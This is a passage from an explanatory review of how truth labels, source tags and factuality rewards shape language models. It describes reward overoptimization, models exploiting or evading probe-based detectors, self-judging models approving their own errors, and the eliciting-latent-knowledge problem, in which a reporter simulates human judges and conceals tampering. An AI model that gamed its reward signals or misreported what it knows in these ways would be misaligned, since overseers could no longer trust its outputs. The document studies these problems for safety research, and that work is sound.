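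Addresses can also steer a trained model. On CommonsenseQA, without worked examples in the prompt, the MeCo model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% after the address of a trivia website, and 53.6% after the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. With worked examples, an invented address suited to each test raised the ten-test average from 56.7% to 57.2%. Choosing an address is close to clamping a truth label, but a trivia address suggests short quiz answers as well as accurate ones, so some of the improvement may come from the format.

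### When tags make a model worse

A model that always has a source tag may not learn to recognize the source from the text. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* using artificial languages, where they knew exactly what information each tag contained. A program generated each sequence in five steps and used one of two sets of grammar rules at each step, which gave 32 possible grammars. The tags listed the rules used in some or all of the steps.

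Half of the training sequences had these tags and half had uninformative placeholders. The researchers then gave each model the beginning of a new sequence, without tags, and checked whether it could finish the sequence grammatically:

| Length of the beginning | Trained without tags | Trained with tags for three steps | Trained with tags for all five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 81% | 7% | 0% |
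| 10 tokens | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 tokens | 82% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 tokens | 83% | 86% | 82% |

When given only five tokens, the models trained with detailed tags almost always failed. Probes suggest this was because their activations early in a sequence contained little or no information about which grammar applied, while those of the model trained without tags contained some. With longer beginnings, this difference largely disappeared, and the model with tags for three steps did slightly better than the one without tags.

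On average, the models trained with tags predicted the next token no better than the ordinary model unless they had the tags at test time. A developer who looked only at the average loss would miss their failures on short beginnings. If real sources behave like these grammars, tags could make a model worse at answering a short question from a user who supplies no source. However, the grammars contain no facts, and the training did not end with a stage without tags, as it does in MeCo.

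### Do models act on source labels?

Source labels can also help when a model reads documents to answer a question, as it does after a web search. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, examined whether ordinary models use them sensibly. They had GPT-4o write documents in the style of sources ranging from the Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction and unattributed conspiracy theories. The documents were about fictional government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so a model couldn't answer from memory.

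In one task, models saw a single unreliable document among irrelevant ones and had to answer a question about it. They were told to disregard untrustworthy sources and to answer "I don't know" if they had no reliable information. Every model still gave the unreliable answer more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly every time. In another task, a reliable document contradicted an unreliable one. For example, an encyclopedia article might give an agency's budget as $11 billion while a character in a story mentioned $9.5 billion. The models did much better here, so they did respond to differences between sources when a better one was available. They also made errors in a third task, which was to write a factual summary from one reliable and one unreliable source.

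When asked, all the models could correctly say which sources were better, but they didn't consistently act on those judgments. Larger models in the same family were not clearly better at this. Models that wrote out their reasoning first did better, apparently because they could rate the sources before answering. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the error rates may not apply to current ones.

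Ahdritz and Kleiman also used 413 pairs of real news articles, each with one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and inserted contradictory details such as the color of someone's shirt. The models made more errors on these pairs. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest the articles were harder to tell apart because both were written in the style of news, which would mean the models had relied partly on style instead of the source's name.

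Jia and Wu's models had the opposite problem, because finetuning had taught them to follow reward notes even when the notes were wrong. Ordinary pretraining doesn't directly teach a model how to use a web address. A developer who wanted a model to weigh sources sensibly would have to avoid both problems.

### Separating a claim from the report of it

MeCo adds a web address to the text but leaves the claim unchanged. If a forum post contains "Marie Curie was born in Paris", the model still learns to write that sentence after the forum's address. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes changing the sentence itself. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls this contextualization.

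A program would convert all training text into two kinds of record. A *communication act* records that someone wrote or said something, with the source, place and date. A *factual observation* records a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven result. Text becomes a communication act unless there is a specific reason to treat it as a factual observation. Even "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, becomes the true statement that a certain person said "Hello!" The record can be true even if the claim inside it is false, as with the pupil's sentence about Curie.

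The system that trains on these records, the Scientist AI Predictor, gives probabilities to statements instead of next tokens. For a statement $y$ and some context $x$, it estimates

$$Q(y\mid x)\;\approx\;P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D_n)$$

Here $D_n$ is the set of $n$ training records, and $P_0$ is the prior, the probabilities before any records are taken into account, which favors simple explanations of how the world works. Updating the prior on the records by Bayes' rule gives the posterior, $P_n$. $Q$ is only an estimate because nobody could compute $P_n$ exactly.

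An ordinary language model's probability for "Warsaw" is the probability that the word comes next, while the Predictor's would be the probability that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. Unlike $V_t$, the Predictor's probability wouldn't depend on what a model is likely to write next. Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor could still make ordinary next-word predictions, because "this text continues with the word Warsaw" is also a statement that can be true or false.

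### A worked record

Bengio and colleagues use a line from the Flat Earth Society's list of frequently asked questions (FAQ), which claims that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². Contextualization turns it into a record that begins "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025", followed by the claim. The Predictor could then give different probabilities to three related statements:

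| Statement | What it is | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth accelerates upward. | The record | 1 |
| The Earth accelerates upward. | The claim inside the record | Close to 0 |
| The society's next FAQ will repeat the claim. | A prediction about people | High |

No record states directly whether the claim is true, so the Predictor must infer its truth as a *latent variable*, meaning one that is not observed. A second model, the Explainer, proposes statements that could help explain each record. For a record of someone claiming X, its proposals must include "X is true". The Predictor assigns each statement a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities to fit the records as a whole.

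Suppose that all the other evidence gives the society's claim a probability of 0.1%. Suppose also that the society would publish the line with a probability of 90% if it were true and 80% if it were false. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{record})=\frac{0.001\times0.9}{0.001\times0.9+0.999\times0.8}\approx0.0011$$

The record raises the probability only from 0.10% to 0.11%, because the society would probably have made the claim either way.

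Several records can be much more informative together. Suppose three encyclopedias give Marie Curie's birthplace as Warsaw and seven forum posts give it as Paris. An ordinary model that copied these frequencies would favor Paris. Now assume that the encyclopedias are right 95% of the time and the posts 60% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that the two cities are the only possibilities and equally likely beforehand. Then the odds are

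$$\frac{P(\text{Warsaw}\mid D)}{P(\text{Paris}\mid D)}=\left(\frac{0.95}{0.05}\right)^{3}\left(\frac{0.40}{0.60}\right)^{7}\approx 401$$

Warsaw therefore has a probability of about 99.8%, although most of the sources say Paris. This result depends heavily on the sources being independent. If the three encyclopedias had copied a single entry, they would count as one source, and the probability would fall to about 53%. The Predictor would need to learn which sources copy from which, as well as how accurate each one is.

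### The case for the Predictor

Bengio and colleagues argue that with enough data and computation, the Predictor would come close to the posterior and would seldom be confident without good reason. They define unjustified confidence using a tolerance $\rho$. The Predictor fails on a question if

$$Q(y\mid x)>1-\tfrac{\rho}{2}\ \text{ while }\ P_n(y\mid x)<1-\rho$$

or if it makes the corresponding mistake near zero. With $\rho=0.1$, it fails if it gives a statement more than 95% when the posterior gives it less than 90%. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues. However, the proof assumes that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on nearly all the questions users ask. Once that is granted, the conclusion follows almost immediately, so the difficult part is achieving the convergence.

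Their larger purpose is safety. Ordinary models learn from text in which people express goals, and may come to imitate those goals. In contextualized data, a goal appears only as something a person expressed, which the Predictor has to explain. Training would use a fixed set of records and never reward an answer for its effects on the world, which would address Trott's worry about rewards.

Training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident, meaning one whose answers raise the odds of a specified harm beyond a set limit even after a safety filter. Bengio and colleagues prove the bound

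$$\text{probability of a dangerous Predictor}\;\le\;C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

To define $R_{\text{shell}}$, they group randomly initialized Predictors by loss and take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share of any group. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a million and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. They expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be tiny because the harms they consider would require many coordinated wrong answers, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because nothing in the training signal favors harmful Predictors. But the theorem assumes that a finite $C_{\text{bad}}$ exists, and neither number can be calculated directly in practice.

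### Assumptions, objections and tests

The Predictor can separate truth from popularity only if facts about the world usually explain the records better than facts about what people say. Bengio and colleagues argue that they will, because human beliefs generally have causes in the world. Curie's birth in Warsaw would explain encyclopedia entries, letters and a birth record at once, whereas a model that considered only what people write would have to account for each separately.

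The argument is weaker for popular misconceptions. The many texts that repeat the superstition about broken mirrors are well explained by people passing on an old saying, but the Predictor would need evidence that favors this explanation over the superstition being true. If a falsehood is widespread and few records contradict it, the posterior may give it a high probability. The Predictor would still be honest in Bengio and colleagues' sense, which requires only that its answers follow from the prior and the data.

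The Predictor must also learn the intended meaning of "X is true", rather than something like "encyclopedias usually state X". Bengio and colleagues expect a wrong meaning to fit the data poorly, because the statement has to agree with paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements. They acknowledge that they only partly solve the related problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents, known as eliciting latent knowledge.

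They also answer several other objections. One is that outside mathematics and formal science, nearly all text would become communication acts, so the Predictor would see few examples of factual statements. They reply that the required "X is true" variables provide practice in every subject, and that scientific measurements provide direct examples. They say this premise still needs testing. Another objection is that contested moral claims may have no definite truth value. Contextualization can record who made such a claim without deciding whether it is true, but the accuracy argument covers only claims that are definitely true or false.

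Contextualization still requires some annotation. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, but most people know it from what others have written, so somebody must decide which statements qualify as facts. A false statement marked as a fact would do more damage than one marked as a communication act, because the Predictor would treat it as something observed. The paper recommends checking the data and allowing for more uncertainty where errors are possible.

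The paper does not test the proposal. It sets requirements for contextualization but provides no algorithm and reports no trained Predictor. Bengio and colleagues plan to train the Predictor from scratch, but they suggest that finetuning an existing language model on contextualized data could provide some evidence sooner.

They also propose testing pairs of statements that differ only in form, such as "Marie Curie was born in Paris" and "A forum post stated that Marie Curie was born in Paris". An experimenter could add hundreds of copies of a false post to the training records. The Predictor should then become more confident that forum posts make the claim, but hardly more confident that the claim is true.

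## What happens when the labels become a training signal?

A truth label can also be used only during training, unlike control tokens and source tags, which are part of the text a model reads. The model then becomes less likely to write a false claim such as "Marie Curie was born in Paris" in any context, not just after a "true" token.

Most methods that use labels as a training signal train a model on its own answers, because those contain the errors the training is meant to correct. The methods differ mainly in how much text each label covers, from a whole answer down to a single word.

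### Choosing between whole answers

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had small, now obsolete Llama models write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. For every pair of biographies of the same person, they labeled as preferred the one with the larger share of claims supported by Wikipedia, as measured by FActScore. A second version scored claims without a reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, a Llama model answered it 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of answers that matched the most common one.

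They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to that copy. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

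In biographies by Llama 2 7B, the average number of wrong claims fell from 5.2 to 2.0, and the average number of correct ones rose from 12.2 to 17.1. The version without reference text reduced wrong claims almost as much, to 2.1, but also slightly reduced correct ones, to 11.3.

The weakness of this method is that an answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. DPO therefore pushes up every part of the preferred answer and pushes down every part of the rejected one. Suppose that a model has written two answers about Marie Curie, with three facts in each:

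| Fact | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | What DPO encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | Warsaw (correct) | Paris (wrong) | Warsaw |
| Physics prize | 1903 (correct) | 1911 (wrong) | 1903 |
| Death | 1936 (wrong) | 1934 (correct) | 1936 |

The first answer is rightly preferred because it has two correct facts to the second's one, but the model also learns the wrong year of death. Over many pairs, such mistakes partly cancel because correct facts appear more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones, which is presumably why the method works.

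### Judging sentences, claims and words

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, removed the misplaced credit by judging each sentence. Their judge, a model called ANAH-v2, gives sentence $s_i$ a label $a_i$, which is 0 if the sentence is correct and 1 if it contains an error. The two terms in the DPO loss then become

$$\mathcal{M}_w=\sum_{i:\,a_i=0}\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})},\qquad \mathcal{M}_l=\sum_{j:\,a_j=1}\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(s_j\mid x,s_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_j\mid x,s_{<j})}$$

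The first sum covers only correct sentences in the preferred answer, and the second covers only wrong sentences in the rejected one. If each fact about Curie had its own sentence, both sentences about her death would drop out of the loss. But a sentence can contain both correct and incorrect facts. If the rejected answer contained "Marie Curie was born in Paris in 1867", training would lower the probability of the correct year as well as the wrong city.

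Huang and Chen (2024), in *FACTALIGN*, also score sentences but don't need pairs. They adapted a loss called KTO, which takes a single verdict on each text and makes good texts more probable and bad ones less so. A sentence counts as good only if Wikipedia supports all its claims. They combine this with a similar loss for whole answers, which count as good if their F1@100 exceeds 0.75. F1@100 is high only if most claims are supported and the answer contains close to 100 supported claims, so a model can't score well by making one safe statement. (The printed formula counts unsupported claims towards the 100 as well, but the reported scores fit a count of supported ones.)

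To reward single claims, a program has to find them again in the original text. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, call their method RLFH. The model in training writes an answer, splits each sentence into claims and checks them against retrieved Wikipedia passages. It gives each claim one of five verdicts, from correct to wrong, with "vague" for claims that the passages can't settle. It also rates how informative the claim is from 1 to 5. The reward for truthfulness is

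$$r_{\text{truth}}=\alpha\,f(k_{\text{truth}})\,|g(k_{\text{info}})|$$

where $f$ turns the verdict $k_{\text{truth}}$ into a positive or negative number, $g$ does the same for the informativeness rating $k_{\text{info}}$, and $\alpha$ is a weight. An error in an important claim therefore costs more than one in a minor detail. The program matches the claim to the words of the original sentence and puts the reward on the claim's last token. A second reward, for each sentence, grows with the number of informative claims, but more and more slowly. Without it, the model could avoid penalties by refusing to answer.

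Even when each reward is on the right token, training can credit the wrong words. Suppose a correct claim gets a reward of +1 and a wrong one gets −1. In "Marie Curie was born in Paris in 1867", "Paris" gets −1 and "1867" gets +1. A simple learning rule would credit each token with all the rewards from that point on, since a token can influence what follows it. The rewards credited to "Paris" would then sum to zero, so training would not discourage the wrong city.

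PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Wen and colleagues used, reduces this problem by comparing the total with an estimate of the model's average total from that point. If the model writes "Warsaw" 75% of the time and always gets the year right, its expected total just before the city is 1.5. "Paris" leads to a total of 0, which is 1.5 below the expected total, and "Warsaw" leads to 2, which is 0.5 above it, so training favours "Warsaw". This comparison resembles the change in $V_t$, the probability that an unfinished claim will turn out true. As a side effect, both teach a model that usually gets Curie's birthplace wrong to avoid mentioning her birth.

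The simplest method that works on single words changes ordinary training instead of adding rewards. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, trained a summarization model on news summaries that often contain details missing from the article. They maximized

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{i=1}^{|S|}M_i\,\log p(S_i\mid D,S_1,\dots,S_{i-1})$$

where $D$ is the article, $S_i$ is the $i$-th word of the summary, and $M_i$ is 1 if a detector judges the word supported and 0 if not. The model therefore isn't trained to produce unsupported words, but the mask doesn't lower their probability either, so any existing tendency to write them can survive.

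Goyal and Durrett's detector judges pairs of grammatically linked words and masks both words if the article doesn't support the link. This can catch a wrong relation, such as "sister" in "Marie Curie was the sister of Pierre Curie", but it also masks harmless words. At its best setting, which they chose using the test data, the detector found 84% of unsupported words, and 62% of the words it flagged were unsupported. For every 100 unsupported words, the mask would miss 16 and remove about 51 supported ones. Training with the mask still helped, as human raters judged 46.5% of the new summaries factual on average, compared with 37.4% without the mask, although they rated summaries of only 50 articles.

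### What does a finer signal add?

Most comparisons between these methods change the training data or the judge as well as the size of the labelled unit. Three sets of experiments come closer to changing only the unit. The scores are percentages of correct claims or sentences:

| Test | Whole answers | Sentences | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask-DPO, scored by ANAH-v2 | 68.4 | 77.5 | |
| Mask-DPO, scored by FActScore | 23.4 | 25.6 | |
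| FactAlign, first round of training | 73.3 | 78.4 | |
| RLFH, Llama 3.1 8B | 64.7 | 66.9 | 68.6 |
| RLFH, Qwen2.5 7B | 65.1 | 65.5 | 66.8 |

A finer signal did better in every comparison, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The masks in Mask-DPO improved results by 9 points when scored by the judge that also labelled the training data, but by only 2 when scored by FActScore. In FactAlign, the "sentences" column uses both kinds of loss, so removing the sentence loss also reduces the total weight on factual accuracy. Huang and Chen also report that the sentence loss sometimes made training unstable, perhaps because too few examples had sentence labels.

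The RLFH comparison is the cleanest because all three versions use the same verdicts and differ only in where the rewards go. However, each model judges its own answers, so the models' judgments may diverge during training. The benefits are modest, and reinforcement learning theory suggests why. Giving the summed rewards at the end doesn't change the total, so the model would learn the same thing either way if the algorithm had a perfect estimate of expected reward. In practice, the algorithm has to learn that estimate from samples, and a total over twenty claims is a much noisier signal of whether the model named one city correctly than a reward placed next to the city's name.

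None of these experiments compares labeling whole claims with labeling single words or tokens. Goyal and Durrett compared their mask with no mask and with a method that discards noisy examples without using factual labels. That method raised the human rating only to 39.1%. Their result favors removing unsupported words from training, but it doesn't show that marking words works better than marking sentences.

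### Are the answers only shorter or vaguer?

A model can raise its share of correct claims by leaving out the ones it is least sure of. Counts of correct and wrong claims per biography make this visible:

| Method and model | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| Tian's method with FActScore, Llama 2 7B | 12.2 → 17.1 | 5.2 → 2.0 |
| Mask-DPO, Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8 → 12.2 | 31.6 → 15.2 |
| RLFH, Llama 3.1 8B | 17.7 → 17.3 | 12.5 → 11.0 |
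| RLFH, Qwen2.5 7B | 20.9 → 17.5 | 23.1 → 15.5 |
| FactAlign, Gemma 2B | 15.6 → 30.9 | 11.8 → 20.8 |

The FactAlign figures come from multiplying the average number of claims by the share that FActScore accepted. The rows aren't comparable with each other. For example, Gu and colleagues measured 31.6 wrong claims and Wen and colleagues measured 12.5, although both teams started with Llama 3.1 8B.

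Mask-DPO's improvement came partly from shorter answers. It removed about half of the wrong claims but more than a quarter of the correct ones. With RLFH, Qwen2.5 also answered fewer of the biography requests, 59% instead of 73%. With FactAlign, Gemma 2B wrote almost twice as many claims, so it made many more errors even though a slightly higher share of its claims was correct. Only Tian and colleagues' method clearly reduced the number of wrong claims and increased the number of correct ones.

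The judge can affect length as much as the method does. When a weaker model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, judged Llama's claims in RLFH, the trained model's biographies contained only 5.7 correct claims and 2.6 wrong ones, compared with 17.3 and 11.0 when Llama judged its own claims. The model judged by DeepSeek-V2-Lite was accurate mainly because it made so few claims.

Vagueness is harder to detect, because "Marie Curie was born in Europe" and "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" each count as one correct claim. Wen and colleagues had a larger model rate how informative each claim was. The ratings mostly rose after training, although slightly more answers had very low ratings. Tian and colleagues noticed simpler sentences and a less conversational style, with facts sometimes out of chronological order, but did not report a comparable measure of how specific the claims were.

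### Verified text can teach a model to guess

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports that finetuning on verified text worked less well than finetuning on the model's own writing. Verified text would be expected to work especially well if truth labels are useful because they keep errors out of training. The researchers tested three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on biographies, plot summaries and medical definitions. They took training text from either Wikipedia or the model's own answers and split it into claims.

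The researchers then filtered the claims in one of two ways. An external filter kept a claim if the Wikipedia article supported it. An internal filter kept a claim if a probe on the model's activations predicted that it was supported. The probe was trained on the external filter's decisions about other subjects. The researchers kept the same number of claims in every version so that length couldn't explain the results. Another model joined the claims into prose. If no claims were left, the training answer was a refusal.

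Mistral 7B produced these results on biographies:

| Training text | Correct claims | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia, internal filter | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Own answers, random claims | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Own answers, external filter | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Own answers, internal filter | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

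The Wikipedia text and the externally filtered answers both contain only supported claims, but finetuning on the model's own claims led to accuracy 15 points higher. Even random claims from a model's own answers, many of them false, did better than Wikipedia text in six of the nine combinations of model and subject. For plot summaries, finetuning on Wikipedia text made two of the models less accurate than no finetuning, with Llama 2's accuracy falling from 47.4% to 25.8%.

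The researchers attribute this to Wikipedia containing many facts the model doesn't know. Suppose a model has never learned when Marie Curie's sister Bronisława Dłuska was born. Training it on an answer with the right date may teach it that date, but it also teaches the model to give a date when it doesn't know one. The model's own answers contain fewer such unknown facts. Consistent with this explanation, the internal filter improved the Wikipedia text by 6 to 30 points where it left any claims to train on, and it generally helped most with subjects that were rare in a large web corpus.

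The internal filter also did better than the external one on the models' own answers in almost every case, although the external filter produced more accurate training text. The test didn't favour the internal filter, since it used the same checker as the external one. But the claims that only the internal filter accepted tended to be shorter and less detailed, so some of the advantage may come from teaching the model to make easier claims.

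All the finetuned versions of Mistral gave much less detail. With the best training text, an average biography went from about 19 correct claims and 44 wrong ones to about 8 correct and 2 or 3 wrong, and the model declined to write 29% of the biographies. Filtering claims at random raised accuracy from 29.6% to 53.4%. Shorter answers alone therefore account for much of the gain, and the choice of which claims to filter out accounts for the rest.

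This restraint partly carries over to new subjects. After Mistral was trained on plot summaries with the internal filter, its biographies were 68.6% correct, but it refused 44.5% of the requests. More varied training data also seems to help. With the same number of questions, Mask-DPO reached 69.0% when each question was about a different topic and 65.0% when each topic had three questions.

### Rewarding a model for repairing its errors

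*Features as Rewards* gives a model an alternative to leaving out doubtful claims. Researchers at the company Goodfire trained Gemma 3 12B on about 20,000 prompts that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro first used web search to label the entities in Gemma's answers, and the researchers trained probes on those labels.

When these probes flag an entity as probably wrong, the program uses a separate prompt to have the model keep, retract or correct it. For "Paris", the model might retract the claim by telling the reader that Curie's birthplace is uncertain, but to correct it, the model would have to name Warsaw. One further probe scores retractions and another scores corrections. The reward is that score multiplied by the original model's ratings of whether the repair is readable and on topic. To stop the model from relying on retractions, which are easier, the researchers steered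 it towards a mix of 60% corrections and 40% retractions.

When the trained model writes, the program draws 32 possible repairs for each suspect entity. It follows the most common decision, picks the repair with the highest grade and inserts it into the answer before the model continues. Gemini found 58% fewer errors than in the original model's answers. The researchers divide this into three parts:

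| Source of the reduction | Share of original errors |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer errors by itself | 10% |
| Inserted repairs make the rest of the answer more accurate | 35% |
| The repairs resolve errors directly | 13% |

Most of the reduction therefore depends on running the probes and repairs alongside the model. If the program saves the repairs separately instead of inserting them, the total reduction is 31%. The original model achieved a similar reduction with the same monitoring and inserted repairs, so much of the effect doesn't require reinforcement learning. The researchers think the inserted repairs make the model more cautious for the rest of the answer, but they haven't established how.

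The probes caught 56% of the errors in the trained model's text. The model corrected 22% of those, properly retracted 36%, and mishandled the other 42%, so it corrected about one in eight of all the errors. A retraction also counts as a success, although it doesn't give the reader the right answer, such as where Curie was born.

Several checks suggest that the model didn't improve just by making fewer claims. Without inserted repairs, it made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original model. With repairs, it made 59.1, too small a drop to explain a 58% reduction. Gemini rated the trained model's answers without repairs better in 50.9% of 1,000 blind comparisons of accuracy, completeness and specificity. Scores on standard tests hardly changed, although MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. In rare cases, repeated repairs caused an answer to break down.

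The main benefit of probes over a stronger judge is lower cost. Probe rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, and the researchers estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. The probes were also better than Gemma's own written judgments. When each method picked the best of 256 repairs, the probes' success rate was nearly 15 percentage points higher.

### What happens to a detector used as a target?

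A detector can become less informative when a model trains against it, even if the model never learns to deceive it. Suppose a text contains 100 wrong entities and 900 correct ones, and training removes everything that Obeso and colleagues' best probe flags. The text would lose 72 errors and 90 correct entities, leaving 28 errors among 838 entities. The error rate would fall from 10% to 3.3%, but the probe would detect none of the remaining errors, because they are the ones it missed originally.

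Training can also make errors harder to detect. If a detector gives confident wording lower error scores, the model can get a higher reward by stating "Paris" more firmly. Tian and colleagues call this overoptimization, where a model gets a high reward by exploiting quirks of the reward function. Penalties for moving away from the original model limit overoptimization but don't remove the incentive for it. If the detector is a probe, training could also change the activations it reads while leaving the errors in the text.

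The best check for overoptimization is a judge independent of the one used in training. Tian and colleagues asked people to check Llama 1's answers against Wikipedia and count the errors. In biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 58% to 85% by their count and from 67% to 92% according to FActScore, the training judge. The gains on medical questions were also large by both measures. This is good evidence against severe overoptimization in that experiment.

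The results for Mask-DPO are less reassuring. On questions like those in training, the share of wrong sentences fell by 56% according to ANAH-v2, the judge that had supplied the training labels, but the share of wrong claims fell by only 8% according to FActScore. Gu and colleagues conclude that the model did not seriously exploit the judge, because both scores improved. The two judges measure different units, but the gap is so large that it is unclear how much of the improvement an independent check would confirm.

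Gu and colleagues also argue that training changed the model's knowledge, not just its choice among answers it could already give. Their evidence is that the trained model stayed ahead even when they picked the best of many answers from each model. But its lead shrank from 23 points with one answer to 13 with 256, and they used ANAH-v2 both to pick the answers and to score them.

Wen and colleagues warn that in RLFH, a model could generate false statements and then approve them, rewarding its own mistakes in a way that would be hard for people to notice. Retrieved Wikipedia passages limit this risk during training, and a different model, Qwen2.5 72B, scored the final results.

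*Features as Rewards* runs the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new model's repairs, so the new model can't raise its reward by changing its activations without changing its text. In a test of one training run, the probes picked successful repairs about as often from the new model's activations as from the frozen copy's. The researchers think this suggests that learning to make good repairs was easier than evading the probes, but say that longer training might change that. Training also never rewarded the model for lowering the scores of the error-detection probes, so it put less pressure on them than on a detector used directly as a reward. Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and judged the final answers with the same prompts and tools, although the researchers also checked its judgments by hand.

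## Does the model learn what is true or what labellers accept?

Every method that uses truth labels trains a model to match somebody's verdicts. If labellers share a mistake, a model that predicts their verdicts fits the labels better than a model that predicts the truth.

### Random and systematic mistakes

Let $t(x)$ be 1 if the claim $x$ is true and 0 if it is false, and let $e(x)$ be the labellers' error rate on that claim. With enough labels, the usual training loss pushes the model's score for $x$ towards the share of labellers who would call it true:

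$$q(x)=t(x)\,\big(1-e(x)\big)+\big(1-t(x)\big)\,e(x)$$

Suppose labellers make careless mistakes on 10% of claims, whatever the claim is about. Then $q$ is 0.9 for every true claim and 0.1 for every false one. The model is less confident than it should be, but a threshold of 0.5 still separates true claims from false ones. Now suppose 90% of labellers believe a popular misconception. For that false claim $q$ is also 0.9, so the model gives it the same score as a true one. Collecting more labels helps with the careless mistakes because it gives a better estimate of $q$, but it can't help with the misconception because $q$ itself stays at 0.9.

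For example, suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims are popular misconceptions. Labellers are wrong about 90% of the time on those and 10% of the time on the rest. The table gives the number of labels that two models would match:

| Model predicts | 950 ordinary claims | 50 misconceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 855 | 5 | 860 |
| The labellers' usual verdict | 855 | 45 | 900 |

The second model is ahead by 40 labels. With a million claims in the same proportions, it would be ahead by 40,000. Asking five people about each claim and taking the majority verdict raises the totals to about 942 and 991. The vote removes most of the slips, but it leaves the model that predicts the truth about 49 labels behind instead of 40.

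A model can gain this advantage just by recognising the kind of claim that labellers get wrong. For example, Obeso and colleagues counted unconfirmed details as errors. If Claude failed to confirm most true details about obscure people, a detector could fit the labels by giving high scores to anything obscure.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a more general form of the problem. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted video looks best. A plan that lets a thief take the diamond and fake the camera image would also look good. To predict the fake image correctly, the system must somehow represent the tampering. The problem is how to train it to report such facts.

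The obvious approach is to add a "reporter" that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would supply the training answers for simple cases, where they understand everything that happened. Two very different reporters could give all the right answers:

- A *direct translator* converts the system's own representation into human terms. The system might represent what is at each point in space, for example, while people think of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The translator would find the point where the diamond is and choose the matching description.
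- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from watching the video.

For the faked video, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is still there. But they agree on every training example, so they have the same loss, and it isn't obvious which one training would produce. If people get even one training answer wrong, the human simulator has the lower loss because it copies the mistake.

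Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling mistakes aside. They expect that enough care could keep such mistakes out of a training set, and they think the problem is hard even without them. They look for any plausible case in which a training strategy fails, so their argument shows that a human simulator is possible but not that it is likely. They also find it plausible that translation is the most natural way for a reporter to answer.

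The same two possibilities exist for a model trained on truth labels:

| Kind of claim | A model that reports what it knows | A model that simulates labellers | Which one the labels favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers check it correctly | Right | Right | Neither |
| Labellers share a mistake | Right, if the model knows better | Wrong | The simulator |
| No labeller can check it | Right, if the model knows the answer | Whatever labellers would assume | Neither, because there is no label |

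Suppose that every biography of Marie Curie gives the same wrong year for one of her journeys, and that a model could infer the right year from scattered letters in its training text. Labellers who search the web would accept the biographies' year. If the model has learned to simulate the labellers, it will produce the wrong year when Trott's label is held at "true", and a detector that has also learned to simulate them will flag the right year.

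Labelling uncheckable claims "unknown" would be honest, but it would train the model to answer "unknown" even when it could work out the answer. Leaving those claims out of training avoids this, but the model's answers about them then depend on how it generalizes from claims that people can check. The Predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose would instead infer the truth of a claim as a latent variable, although nobody has tested whether the variable it finds would be the intended one.

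Christiano and colleagues recommend that a developer who had to act now train many reporters on varied data, including labels from people who might make different mistakes and a small set labelled with extreme care. If any reporter flags tampering, people should treat the plan as suspect. The equivalent for truth labels would be to check any claim on which differently trained detectors disagree. This check can't reveal a mistake that all the labellers share.

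### A procedure for judging accuracy

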